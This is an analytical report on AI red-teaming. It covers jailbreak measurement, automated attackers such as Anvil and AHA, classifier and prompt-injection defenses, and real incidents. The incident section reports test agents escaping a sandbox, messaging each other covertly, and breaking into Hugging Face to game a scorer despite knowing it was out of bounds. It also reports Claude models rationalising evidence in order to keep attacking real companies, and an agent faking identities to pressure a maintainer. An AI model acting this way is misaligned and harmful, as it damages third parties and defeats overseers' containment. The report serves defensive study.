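The panel never sees harmful replies that the scorer missed, so it can't correct those errors. Some of these replies are easy to miss. In a sample of unanimously confirmed replies from Fable 5.1, about a fifth began with a refusal, a defensive remark or an educational framing, then supplied the harmful material. Nguyen and colleagues found the opposite problem, replies that contained no refusal but nothing useful either. A judge has to read the whole reply, because the opening sentence doesn't reliably show whether the rest is harmful.

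Empty replies also affect the ranking, because they can't count as jailbreaks. Fable 5 returned nothing in 43.9% of the attempts in the second table, compared with 9.0% for Opus 4.8. Among branching searches that did get a reply, the success rates were nearly the same, 9.74% for Fable 5 and 10.13% for Opus 4.8. An empty reply protects the public as well as any other refusal, but a model that returns more of them will look more robust in a test of harmful requests, even if it is just as easy to persuade once it answers. A fair ranking would also report how often each model refuses harmless requests.

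### How much help a successful jailbreak gives

Getting past a model's safeguards is less useful if the method also makes the model perform worse, a loss researchers call the jailbreak tax. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic measured this loss in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, using 28 jailbreaks and five tests of ability. The small model Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its performance, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when given the most time to think. Performance fell more on tasks that required reasoning than on those that required recall.

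The best jailbreaks barely reduce a model's ability. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the UK AI Security Institute's automated attack, evaded classifiers nearly every time with almost no loss of ability. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks degrading a model's answers when they argue that the model is safe. A bypass is therefore a better sign of real danger in a leading model than in a small one, though it doesn't show how dangerous the requested help was.

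Developers have no agreed framework for describing the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic acknowledges this and has published a draft framework for comment. A count of successes can treat a jailbreak that unlocks minor misbehavior the same as one that unlocks a wide range of harmful help. Anvil's biology test avoids part of this problem by comparing severity instead, but its result depends on whoever assigns the severity scores.

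This problem had political consequences in June 2026, when a reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 led the US government to impose export controls. The security researcher Katie Moussouris told The Atlantic that the behavior was just "the model working as intended" for cyberdefense (quoted in Willison, 2026). Repairing a flaw takes much of the same information as exploiting it, so competent judges can disagree about whether a given reply means a safeguard failed. The models returned by July 1 with new safeguards. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, though this doesn't settle whether Anthropic should have to block it.

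### Whether the comparison was fair

Anvil had better access than a typical bounty participant. It could probe classifier scores, and it used a Claude model without the safeguards that would have stopped most of its sessions. A human tester seeking the same help through a commercial Claude account would probably have faced those safeguards.

Anthropic has found that access helps human testers too. Testers from the US and UK governments could find more sophisticated flaws when it gave them early versions of its safeguards and models with different levels of protection, including none. Anvil's lead over bounty participants therefore reflects both automation and access. To measure the two effects separately, Anthropic could give some skilled testers Anvil's tools and restrict one version of Anvil to what a customer sees.

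This unfairness hardly matters when developers test their own products, because they have full access. It matters much more for predicting what criminals can do, since they would have neither the scores nor the unrestricted Claude model.

The rewards also differed. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a public contest in 2025 that offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It drew 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats, and four teams shared $55,000. Anthropic paid about 18 cents per chat, and most participants presumably earned nothing. Contests like this give people good reason to submit a jailbreak as soon as it qualifies, or to give up once someone else is likely to win. These incentives to stop early don't apply to Anvil. If the 2026 bounties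 had similar rules, some human testers may have submitted less severe jailbreaks than they could have developed.

Anthropic said in February that it wanted its testing to stay ahead even of teams working for hostile governments. Such a team would have different incentives and much more time than a group of bounty participants who together work 60 hours a week, so the group is a weak stand-in. Comparing Anvil with a team like the UK AI Security Institute's, which spent months developing its attack, would be a harder test.

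Anthropic also chose the questions, built the attacker, defined success and announced the result. It had an interest in meeting its own public goal, but its incentives were less one-sided than usual because every success for Anvil also exposed a weakness in an Anthropic product. The goal's wording, "more substantial in aggregate", left plenty of room for judgment because it set no numerical threshold. The strict rule in the cybersecurity test was defensible, but it removed nine of the experts' 11 successes and none of Anvil's. Outside graders who did not know which side had produced each attack would make both results more convincing.

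Independent researchers would struggle to repeat the comparison. The Italian institute abandoned one set of tests on Fable 5.1 because of the cost, even though it was using a much smaller attacker. A full replication would need Anthropic's classifiers, its biology questions and a capable model that will attack the classifiers, none of which Anthropic could safely publish. Anthropic has promised to embed independent evaluators with deeper access than outside testers usually get, and they could rerun the biology comparison without making this material public.

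## Whether the fixes hold against new attacks

Anvil's findings make Claude safer only if the resulting fixes also stop attacks that Anvil never tried. An attacker can usually reword an old attack faster than a developer can find and block the new wording, so a fix that stops only the original attack gives little protection.

### An attack, its family and the condition behind it

Suppose a developer discovers that a planted email can make an assistant forward private mail to a stranger. The quickest fix is a filter that recognizes that email. It takes minutes to write and almost never blocks legitimate mail, but it fails as soon as the attacker changes the text.

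The developer could instead train the model, or a classifier in front of it, on many variants of the email. If the training works, the system learns to recognize attacks that use the same technique, even when they are reworded. An attacker who uses a different technique can still get through.

The developer could also remove the condition that made the theft possible, in this case by letting the assistant send only to known recipients. That works even against techniques nobody has thought of yet. But many weaknesses depend on conditions that ordinary code can't check. When a chatbot gives a dangerous answer, the condition is roughly that the model has learned the answer and that someone can get the model to reveal it.

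A developer who fixes families of attacks still doesn't know how many families remain. Suppose ten techniques each work on 20% of attempts against an agent, and the developer blocks nine of them completely. In a test that uses all ten equally, the success rate would fall from 20% to 2%. An attacker who rotates through the techniques would need about 45 attempts on average for a first success, up from 5. But once the attacker knows which technique still works, each further success would take an average of 5 attempts, the same as before the fixes.

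In *AutoPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) equate a system's robustness with the share of scenarios in which it withstands the best attacks of the class it resists least well, because an attacker needs only one class that works. A test that omits that class therefore overestimates robustness. They cite a Google DeepMind result in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but withstood an attacker restricted to one technique in only 36%. The general attacker was free to use that technique too and should have done at least as well, so its search had evidently missed how well the technique worked.

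### Blocking a family from one example

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block each family soon after seeing an example of it, rather than try to build a model that resists every jailbreak.

The researchers tested the idea with six published jailbreak strategies on GPT-4o and two smaller open-weight models, each behind a classifier that screened inputs. A language model turned the observed jailbreaks into 1,000 variants for each strategy. Of five ways to use these variants for defense, retraining the classifier on them worked best. With a single observed example of each strategy, retraining cut the share of successful attempts by an average of 99.6% for new attempts with the same strategies, and by 93.6% for altered versions that the classifier had not seen.

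Both results look excellent, but the retrained classifier worked less well on altered attacks, whose success rate fell to 6.4% of its original level, compared with 0.4% for familiar ones. Another of the five defenses, a filter that matched text patterns in inputs, also did well on familiar strategies but lost much more of its effect on altered ones. The retrained classifier refused few additional harmless requests, perhaps partly because its training and test drew harmless chats from the same collection.

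Generating more variants helped much more than using a more capable model to write them. This is good news for developers, who can easily generate more.

The experiment favored the developer in two ways. Peng and colleagues chose the altered versions in advance, so no attacker studied the retrained classifier and looked for a way around it. They also assumed that the developer could recognize a successful jailbreak afterward. A developer that keeps poor logs may never find the first example it needs in order to respond.

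Anthropic has since included rapid response in the safeguards plan for its ASL-3 standard, which covers models that could significantly help someone make chemical or biological weapons. But Anthropic says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers."

### Many findings, few techniques

Automated attackers can supply thousands of working attacks for this kind of training, but those attacks may all be very similar. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a study of this problem by researchers from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH. They ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. They then retrained a separate copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen.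 The last column gives the result for the most successful of the three attacks.

| Tool | Practice tasks broken | Working attacks found | Test tasks hijacked after retraining |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 19 of 40 (47.5%) |
| RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 11 of 40 (27.5%) |

The tool that found more attacks produced the weaker defense. Both retrained copies of the model had probably still improved on the original, though, because the researchers chose 40 test tasks on which simple attacks had already beaten the unprotected model.

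The evidence is also weak. If the two collections were equally good for training, a gap of at least eight tasks out of 40 would occur by chance roughly one time in ten. The researchers saw the same pattern in three of four setups, but a fair coin gives three or more heads in four tosses almost a third of the time. The two collections also came from different tools, so they differed in more than size.

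Damianakis and Psounis cite a more direct test by He and colleagues, in which adding automatically generated attacks to a model's training raised the success rate of an unseen family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%. The added attacks clustered on two templates. The extra training material itself apparently made the model more vulnerable, though the increase was small.

The Waterloo team explains this partly by the tendency of an attack tool to keep using a technique once it works. Both tools have checks meant to force variety, but the checks measure differences in wording. RL-Hammer could satisfy its check with superficial edits such as changing capital letters. By the team's own measure, both collections gained little variety after the early part of training, so most later attacks were near copies of earlier ones.

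A high success rate can hide this repetition. Damianakis and Psounis compared two ways of running their own attacker against the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B, each with 529 attempts per scenario. One broke 67.0% of the scenarios using 20 of the 34 techniques in their catalog, and the other broke 42.9% using 31. The first is better for showing that a system is vulnerable, but the second probably gives a developer more to fix. Damianakis and Psounis have not trained a model on either set of attacks, so they can't say how much the added variety would help.

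The problem also affects how we judge defenses. Damianakis and Psounis report results from ASPIRE, another automated red-teaming system, for three of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke. Spotlighting removed 7.3% of the distinct vulnerabilities, PIGuard 12.5% and MELON 18.8%. All three lowered the attack success rate, PIGuard the most, but none reduced the number of attack methods that worked.

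Training a model to resist one attack can also make it more vulnerable to another. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic found that teaching a model to recognize injections in tool results made early versions more likely to obey instructions hidden in text that a user pastes. A developer that tested only tool results would have seen the improvement and missed the added vulnerability.

Developers know the danger of automated attackers repeating themselves. Google DeepMind rewards its attacker for finding different techniques but not for new wordings. Wallace and colleagues wanted GPT-Red to produce varied attacks even for the same goal in the same environment. The Waterloo team's system, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attacker an extra reward for each new technique. PIPETTE also trains the agent to check whether an action serves the user's request before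 taking it.

On AgentDojo, standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time against two small models trained with PIPETTE. Attackers who kept revising for about 250 attempts succeeded on up to 10% of the same 40 difficult tasks on the three models tested this way. The hardened Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the original's 61.86%, so its added safety did not come from refusing tasks. But PIPETTE changed both the attacks and the training, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the gain came from variety.

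Some commercial training seems to carry over to unfamiliar attackers. Damianakis and Psounis tested Claude Haiku 5.5 against four adaptive attackers, including three built by other researchers. None broke more than 6.2% of the AgentDojo scenarios, while two runs of their own attacker together broke 70.6% on Qwen3.6-35B. However, an open-weight model wrote their attacks, and a stronger model might have done better against Haiku.

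### Findings that carry over to new cases

Sorting attacks by technique doesn't show a developer why they work. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) built an automated attacker called AHA that keeps an explanation of each weakness it finds, including the condition that allows the attack and the evidence that would prove the explanation wrong. If an attack later fails, a tester can use this record to check whether the condition is gone or the explanation was wrong, which a stored attack alone wouldn't show.

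The researchers tested two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They ran each with three models from other companies, MiniMax-M2.7, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the results are weak evidence about Claude Code running Claude or Codex running GPT.

The tests used three benchmarks. In AgentHazard the attacker is the user, in AgentDyn the attacker hides instructions in outside content, and DTap includes both kinds of attack. AHA searched for weaknesses on one set of cases. The researchers then froze its explanations and allowed it one attack on each of 90 AgentHazard cases, 56 AgentDyn cases and 98 DTap cases that it had not seen. It could not retry or learn from the results.

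The table gives the share of held-out cases in which the attack succeeded, averaged over the two agents and three models. AutoRISE was the best of five alternative attackers overall. The last column covers attacks that the benchmarks' creators had already published.

| Benchmark | AHA | AutoRISE | Published attacks, replayed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AgentHazard | 76.1% | 54.1% | 60.0% |
| AgentDyn | 22.6% | 6.3% | 8.0% |
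| DTap | 42.2% | 38.1% | 42.9% |
| Average | 47.0% | 32.8% | 37.0% |

AHA beat the best of the five alternatives by 14.2 percentage points and needed fewer attempts during discovery than any of them. Replayed attacks that came with the benchmarks also beat all five alternatives on average and did slightly better than AHA on DTap, but AHA had to apply what it had learned from other cases.

Part of AHA's lead came from using better models. AHA ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, while most of the alternatives generated their attacks with Qwen-3.7-Max. Mao and colleagues reran AHA with Qwen against DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code and compared it with the four alternatives that had used Qwen. AHA tied with the best of them on AgentHazard and led by only one point on DTap, but it still led by almost 11 points on AgentDyn.

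#### Why success during discovery was misleading

AHA includes a reviewing agent, the critic, that regularly looks for gaps and poor explanations in what the system has learned. The researchers reran the whole process without the critic in one setting, AgentHazard with MiniMax-M2.7 in Claude Code. The success rate during discovery hardly changed, falling from 74.00% to 72.46%, but on the held-out cases it fell by 17.78 points, equivalent to 16 of the 90 cases.

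During discovery, the attacker sees the result of each attempt and can adjust the next one. It can succeed either by finding a real weakness or by finding something that happens to work on the cases in front of it. Both count as successes until the attacker faces a new case with only one attempt. Without the critic, the number of effective explanations fell from ten to seven, so the critic was evidently removing explanations that did not apply beyond the original cases.

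The effect was largest in that setting. Across the six combinations of benchmark and agent, removing the critic lowered held-out success by about 6 points on average, though it made no difference in one combination. Removing the requirement to state in advance what would disprove an explanation lowered held-out success in all six, by an average of 13.36 points.

A developer could likewise fix every flaw its attacker found during discovery, reduce the success rate of those attacks to zero, and still have a product that fails against the next set of attacks.

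Some weaknesses carried over even between models. On AgentHazard, explanations learned on one model were on average 88% as successful against a second model as those learned on the second model itself, but results varied widely. Explanations learned on MiniMax succeeded in only 43.33% of cases on Kimi, compared with 71.11% for those learned on Kimi. Explanations from DTap succeeded only 7.7% of the time on AgentDyn. A developer who finds a weakness in one product has good reason to check others, but can't assume that a clean result on one applies to the rest.

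#### Repairs aimed at conditions

Mao and colleagues then used evidence from discovery to design one repair for each family of weaknesses, targeting the condition that made those weaknesses possible. One repair might check for authorization before a privileged action, and another might check the combined effect of several steps before the agent carries them out. They made the repairs in the software that runs the agent or connects it to its tools, so they didn't have to retrain a model.

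With all the repairs, the success rate of the held-out AgentHazard attacks fell by an average of 41.11 percentage points, from 76.1% to 35.0%. With the best general defense, the safeguard classifier Llama Guard 3, the rate was 14.44 points higher than with the repairs. Knowing why an attack works seems to lead to a better fix than screening for harmful messages.

After the repairs, 36.67% of the attacks still worked on Claude Code and 33.33% on Codex. Seven attack families appeared in AgentHazard, and even after each had its own repair, the success rates of two were on average about 33 percentage points higher than those of the other five. These two may depend on how the model interprets a request, which a check on its actions can't easily detect.

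The bigger limitation is that the repaired agents faced attacks written before the repairs existed. An authorization check should withstand reworded attacks better than a filter, but an attacker could look for an action the check doesn't cover. The 41-point drop is probably the most these repairs would achieve against an attacker who adapts. Running AHA's discovery process again on the repaired agents would better test whether the repairs hold against new attacks.

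Damianakis and Psounis ran a similar replay against Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, three defenses that work outside the model. Between 2.6% and 8.3% of the injections that had succeeded on the unprotected agent succeeded again, depending on the defense. They describe these rates as a lower bound because their attacker did not adapt to the defenses. The defenses also lowered the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed by 18 to 32 percentage points.

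### Comparing classifier versions with Anvil

Anthropic used Anvil to check whether its fixes worked. 智东西 describes a comparison of successive classifiers that stop users from extracting a model's hidden reasoning. The results don't cover the biology or cybersecurity classifiers that Anvil also attacked.

A full evaluation took about a day. Anthropic cut this to three hours with a library of 79 test sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. The shorter test ranked the classifier versions in the same order as the full evaluation. Anthropic also replayed a fixed set of attacks and measured how often attempts to extract reasoning succeeded in real traffic.

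| Measure | Model | Earlier classifiers | Later classifiers |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Attacks missed in a static test | Not specified | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Requests Anvil needed for substantial leaks in half the sessions | Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| Requests Anvil needed for substantial leaks in half the sessions | Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Successful extraction in real traffic | Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
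| Successful extraction in real traffic | Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

All the measures improved, but by very different amounts. Misses in the static test fell by a factor of almost 80, while Anvil needed only 3.0 to 3.4 times as many requests as before. A developer who used only the static test would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

How much a threefold increase in the number of requests helps depends on the other safeguards. A script sending one request a second would take two and a half hours to send 9,003 requests, compared with 44 minutes for 2,631, which would do little to deter a determined attacker. But if Anthropic closed each account after 200 requests, the attacker would need about 45 accounts instead of 13, assuming progress on one account carried over to the next.

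Anvil may also have had an easier or harder task than a real attacker, because its test sessions began with strategies that had already worked. This saves time but favors a classifier trained to block those strategies. The library would also not reveal any improvement or weakness that involves only methods that human testers used and Anvil did not.

#### Why the fall in real traffic is hard to interpret

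In real traffic, the most relevant measure for the public, the attack success rate fell by more than half on Opus 5 and to zero on Fable 5.1. Anthropic does not attribute the whole drop to Anvil, because it improved several other safeguards in the same period.

Much else was changing at Anthropic in 2026, including how it detected misuse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude rates the safety of each conversation right after it replies. On Claude Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of the most serious ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Anthropic has used self-assessment since June, partly to improve its other classifiers. The paper does not connect it to the fall in extracted reasoning, but a change like this could lower the success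 rate even without Anvil.

The attackers may have changed too. With the same classifier, the success rate would fall if skilled attackers gave up and beginners kept trying, and rise if the beginners left first. The number of attempts also matters, particularly when the success rate is zero. No successes in 100 attempts would be weak evidence, while none in 10,000 would be strong. And a developer can count only the successes it detects, so a new method that evades both the classifier and the monitoring would look like an improvement.

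Anthropic could separate some of these effects by silently running the old classifier on the same traffic as the new one and recording which attempts the old one would have blocked. This would hold the attackers constant, at least until a block led one of them to try something else.

### Which measures of progress are informative

The number of attacks found and fixed is the least informative measure. The two collections in the Waterloo study contained thousands of working attacks, and the larger one was apparently less useful. The number of distinct techniques is a better measure, although it depends on how researchers sort attacks into techniques. Damianakis and Psounis used a language model to label their attacks, and the catalog of techniques will grow as researchers discover new ones.

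A static test is informative mainly when an old attack starts working again after an update, which shows that something has broken. If the old attacks keep failing, the developer learns only that the fixes still cover known attacks.

The number of requests an adaptive attacker needs is a more informative measure, as long as the attacker stays the same. Anvil improves with the Claude model behind it, so a better classifier could face a better attacker and show no increase in the number of requests needed. Anthropic can avoid this by running each new version of Anvil against the old classifiers too. It should also report results separately for each family of attacks, because the average can be good even if one family still works easily.

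The most direct way to test whether a fix generalizes is to try it on attacks that weren't used to develop it. Developers often have suitable attacks already. For example, human testers used 18 types of strategy that Anvil did not, so Anthropic could harden a classifier using only Anvil's findings and then see how many of those 18 it stops. Skilled attackers should also get time to adapt to the new classifier, because a fixed set of attacks, even unfamiliar ones, can't adapt to it. The developer would also need to measure how often the classifier blocks harmless requests, since one that blocks everything would pass the other tests.

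## Automated attacks recorded on live systems

AI agents have broken into real companies, in some cases working for days without a person directing each step. But most of their targets were ordinary computer systems rather than AI systems, and the best-documented intrusions were accidents during safety tests, so the records so far only partly match the experiments. Investigators of a real intrusion also have to work out from whatever records survive who attacked, what counts as success and how many attempts the attacker made, all of which researchers know in an experiment.

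| Case | Who or what attacked | Target | Did a person intend harm? | Evidence of autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, September 2025 | Operators directing Claude Code | About thirty organizations | Yes | Anthropic's records of its own model |
| hackerbot-claw, February to March 2026 | A bot with an unknown owner | Open-source build systems, some with AI coding agents | Apparently | The bot's own profile |
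| Attack on AI workflow software, 2026 | A criminal and an agent | Software for building AI workflows | Yes | A captured attack, in which a person later took over |
| JADEPUFFER ransomware, July 2026 | An agent with an unknown owner | A victim's systems | Yes | Investigators' inference from its behavior |
| Agent that uses hijacked models, summer 2026 | Unknown operators | Exposed AI models, then other servers | Yes | Captured instructions, but no observed attack |
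| Binance theft, October 2026 | Hackers whom the FBI links to North Korea | A cryptocurrency exchange and its AI tool | Yes | Little, since the AI tool was the victim's |
| Claude evaluation incidents, from January 2026 | Claude models under test | Companies' ordinary systems | No | Transcripts of the tests |
| Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | OpenAI models under test | A platform that hosts AI models | No | Transcripts and the victim's logs |

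### Deliberate attacks

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group that was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organizations at once. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Two months later the company published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), in which it concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Anthropic also estimated in the report, as quoted by The Blaze, that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work on its own, at request rates no person could match.

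The percentage may understate how much the campaign depended on people, because the remaining 10% to 20% may have included choosing the targets and deciding what to steal. Anthropic also published no code, network records or technical traces that outsiders could have used to check the figure. The targets were organizations' computer systems, so the only AI system the group had to manipulate was Claude. The operators did that themselves by misleading it about the purpose of the work.

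The attacks by a bot called hackerbot-claw were closer to those in the experiments, because some of its targets were AI agents. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) describes a week of attacks in February 2026 on the systems that open-source projects use to test and publish code automatically. The bot ran its own code on several of these systems and stole a credential with permission to change one of the most popular projects on GitHub. *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (InfoQ, 2026) lists Microsoft, Datadog and Aqua Security among the owners of the targeted projects. An open-source security group issued a warning on March 1, while the attacks were still going on (Robinson, 2026, *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*).

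On February 28 the bot tried a prompt injection against a project's Claude-based coding workflow, but defenders detected and blocked it, according to Orca Security. A sysdesign-wiki summary of Datadog's account of two attacks credits an AI-based detector with catching one and the coding agent's own defenses against prompt injection with blocking the other. These successes on live systems are weak evidence that the same defenses would stop attackers as persistent as those in the experiments by Nasr and colleagues.

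The bot's autonomy is also uncertain. Its account described it as an autonomous security research agent, and Pillar Security lists Claude Opus 4.5 as its "claimed model." Both claims came from whoever ran the account, who had reasons to exaggerate the bot's independence or to make theft look like research.

In another case, researchers captured an agent's attack as it happened. Deepwatch's *Active Exploitation, AI-Orchestrated Attacks, RCE, Session Hijacking* describes a criminal who used a chat message to start an agent running on a DeepSeek model. The agent attacked a platform for building AI workflows, failed, and then researched and chose another platform without new instructions. When it couldn't get past login barriers, the criminal took over and used conventional methods. Although the target was part of an AI system, the agent attacked its ordinary software and didn't need to manipulate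 a model.

Fidelis Security describes JADEPUFFER, an intrusion disclosed in July 2026 by the security company Sysdig, which considers it the first fully documented ransomware attack run from start to finish by an AI agent. The attack used no new techniques. After a failed login, the agent had a working fix in 31 seconds, faster than most people could manage. A conventional program with a prepared alternative could be just as fast, so the speed is persuasive evidence of an AI agent only if there is also evidence that it worked out the fix itself.

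#### An agent that runs on other people's models

Researchers at Symantec, a security company, found an agent designed to run on AI models that other people pay for. They set up a honeypot, a decoy that imitates a vulnerable system, to look like an AI service open to anyone on the internet. In summer 2026 the agent's operators sent the honeypot the agent's full instructions. Poireault (2026) reports in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* that the instructions allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval. The agent was supposed to find new targets, steal credentials and install software that mines cryptocurrency.

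The decoy didn't run any of the attacker's tools. The captured instructions are good evidence of what the operators wanted, but they don't show that the agent could have done what it was told, such as keep going for 100,000 steps, or that it ever broke into a real system.

The instructions included a jailbreak meant to make commercial models cooperate. According to Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, the jailbreak accompanied the operators' requests from the start. The agent used a prepared jailbreak rather than searching for one.

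The case reveals a weakness in account bans. An attacker with a stolen key spends the victim's money and risks a ban on the victim's account. If a company runs a model on its own servers and an attacker hijacks it, no outside developer is watching the traffic, so criminals who find enough exposed models may not need fifty accounts of their own.

#### The victim's own AI tool

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (The Record, 2026) reports that the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. According to Futurism's account of Binance's investigation, the hackers spent months preparing, which included holding sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool.

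The AI tool belonged to Binance. Ori Segal, a security executive whom The Jerusalem Post interviewed for *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), argued that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. If he is right, the theft supports limiting what a hijacked AI system can do but provides little evidence about automated attackers. The tool was also not solely responsible for the loss, because people spent months creating the opportunity to use it.

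#### Demonstrations are not crimes

The July 2026 reports on browser assistants, agent memory, backdoors and connectors described researchers' findings, not attacks on victims. Lists of incidents can include both. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor, describes a demonstration by researchers at Mozilla's 0DIN program, who showed that hidden instructions in a code repository could make Claude Code give an attacker access to a developer's machine. The weakness was real, but counting every entry in such a list as a crime overstates how often criminals exploit these weaknesses.

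Hackerbot-claw is the only deliberate case in which a reportedly autonomous attacker targeted an AI agent in use, and the known attempts on Claude-based agents failed. The case against Binance involved a hijacked AI tool, but it has not been established that the attacker was automated. The other criminal agents attacked conventional software or looked for models to exploit.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

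The most serious automated intrusion with a detailed public record began in July 2026 as an OpenAI test of how well its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI used ExploitGym, a public benchmark that Anthropic also used to test Anvil, and switched off the safeguards that would normally block such work. The models were supposed to stay in a sandbox without internet access. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

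Agents escaped the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The table uses the dates in OpenAI's August technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal OpenAI team observes agents exchanging unauthorized messages and reaching the internet |
| June 27 | An alert leads responders to an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
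| July 5 | A second alert reveals that agents control an internal software service, and OpenAI takes it offline |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes cybersecurity tests |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was responsible |
| July 17 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
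| July 19 | An alert reveals suspicious activity inside OpenAI |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. They also reached five datasets with solutions to security challenges, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models.

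Outside investigators Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

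This resembles the laboratory attacks in one important way. Tens of thousands of agents worked on the benchmark, and a useful discovery by one quickly became available to hundreds of others. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Agents had a large budget for attempting tasks that may be impossible, which evidently encouraged them to look for other ways to get a passing score.

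OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues say instead that the agents could already generate the answers but expected an automated scorer to reject them, so they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. On either account, nobody at OpenAI intended the attack. But the agents' recorded reasoning acknowledged that Hugging Face was out of bounds, so they did not simply mistake it for part of the test.

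OpenAI says its production safeguards would have made such attacks much less likely. In early experiments, the setup and instructions of its coding product reduced agents' tendency to attack systems outside a test to less than 1% of the original level. The incident is therefore poor evidence of what a customer's agent would do, but better evidence of what criminals could do with a similarly capable model without safeguards.

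### The Claude incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on July 23, and by the next day the company had found six runs in which Claude models entered the systems of three real organizations. The earliest of these runs dated from April.

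In the tests, Claude was asked to break into a fictional target and told that it had no internet access. An outside partner had built the test environment, and a configuration error had left it connected to the internet, so Claude didn't have to escape the environment to get online.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and obtained credentials and several hundred rows of data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after identifying the target as real.

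The first review had missed some transcripts. In September Anthropic disclosed one more incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a real system in January 2026. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it had attributed them mainly to operational failure, because Claude's reasoning repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. In its September analysis, it gave less weight to that reasoning. In the Mythos 5 case, researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, and the model usually continued until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and had pursued the task recklessly.

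The UK AI Security Institute had a separate incident while testing Mythos 5 with internet access it had deliberately provided. Alspach (2026), in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*, reports that an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. Nobody had told the agent to deceive people. The maintainer could refuse the code, unlike an automated system that installs whatever package it finds.

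In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of Sophos treats the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents as failures of containment more than evidence of a new kind of attacker. That explanation fits Anthropic's configuration error well but the Hugging Face case less well, because OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws to get out. Even so, OpenAI had received several warnings by then, and better containment might have stopped the attack before it reached another company.

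### How long it took people to notice

On Saturday, July 11, the busiest day of the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents took 7,677 recorded actions, or about one every 11 seconds. They went from running code on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face cut off their network access the following Monday.

According to noze, Hugging Face's security tools had produced warnings, but nothing combined them into one sufficiently urgent alert while the attack was under way. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI-assisted detection with finally connecting the signals. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes, including on weekends.

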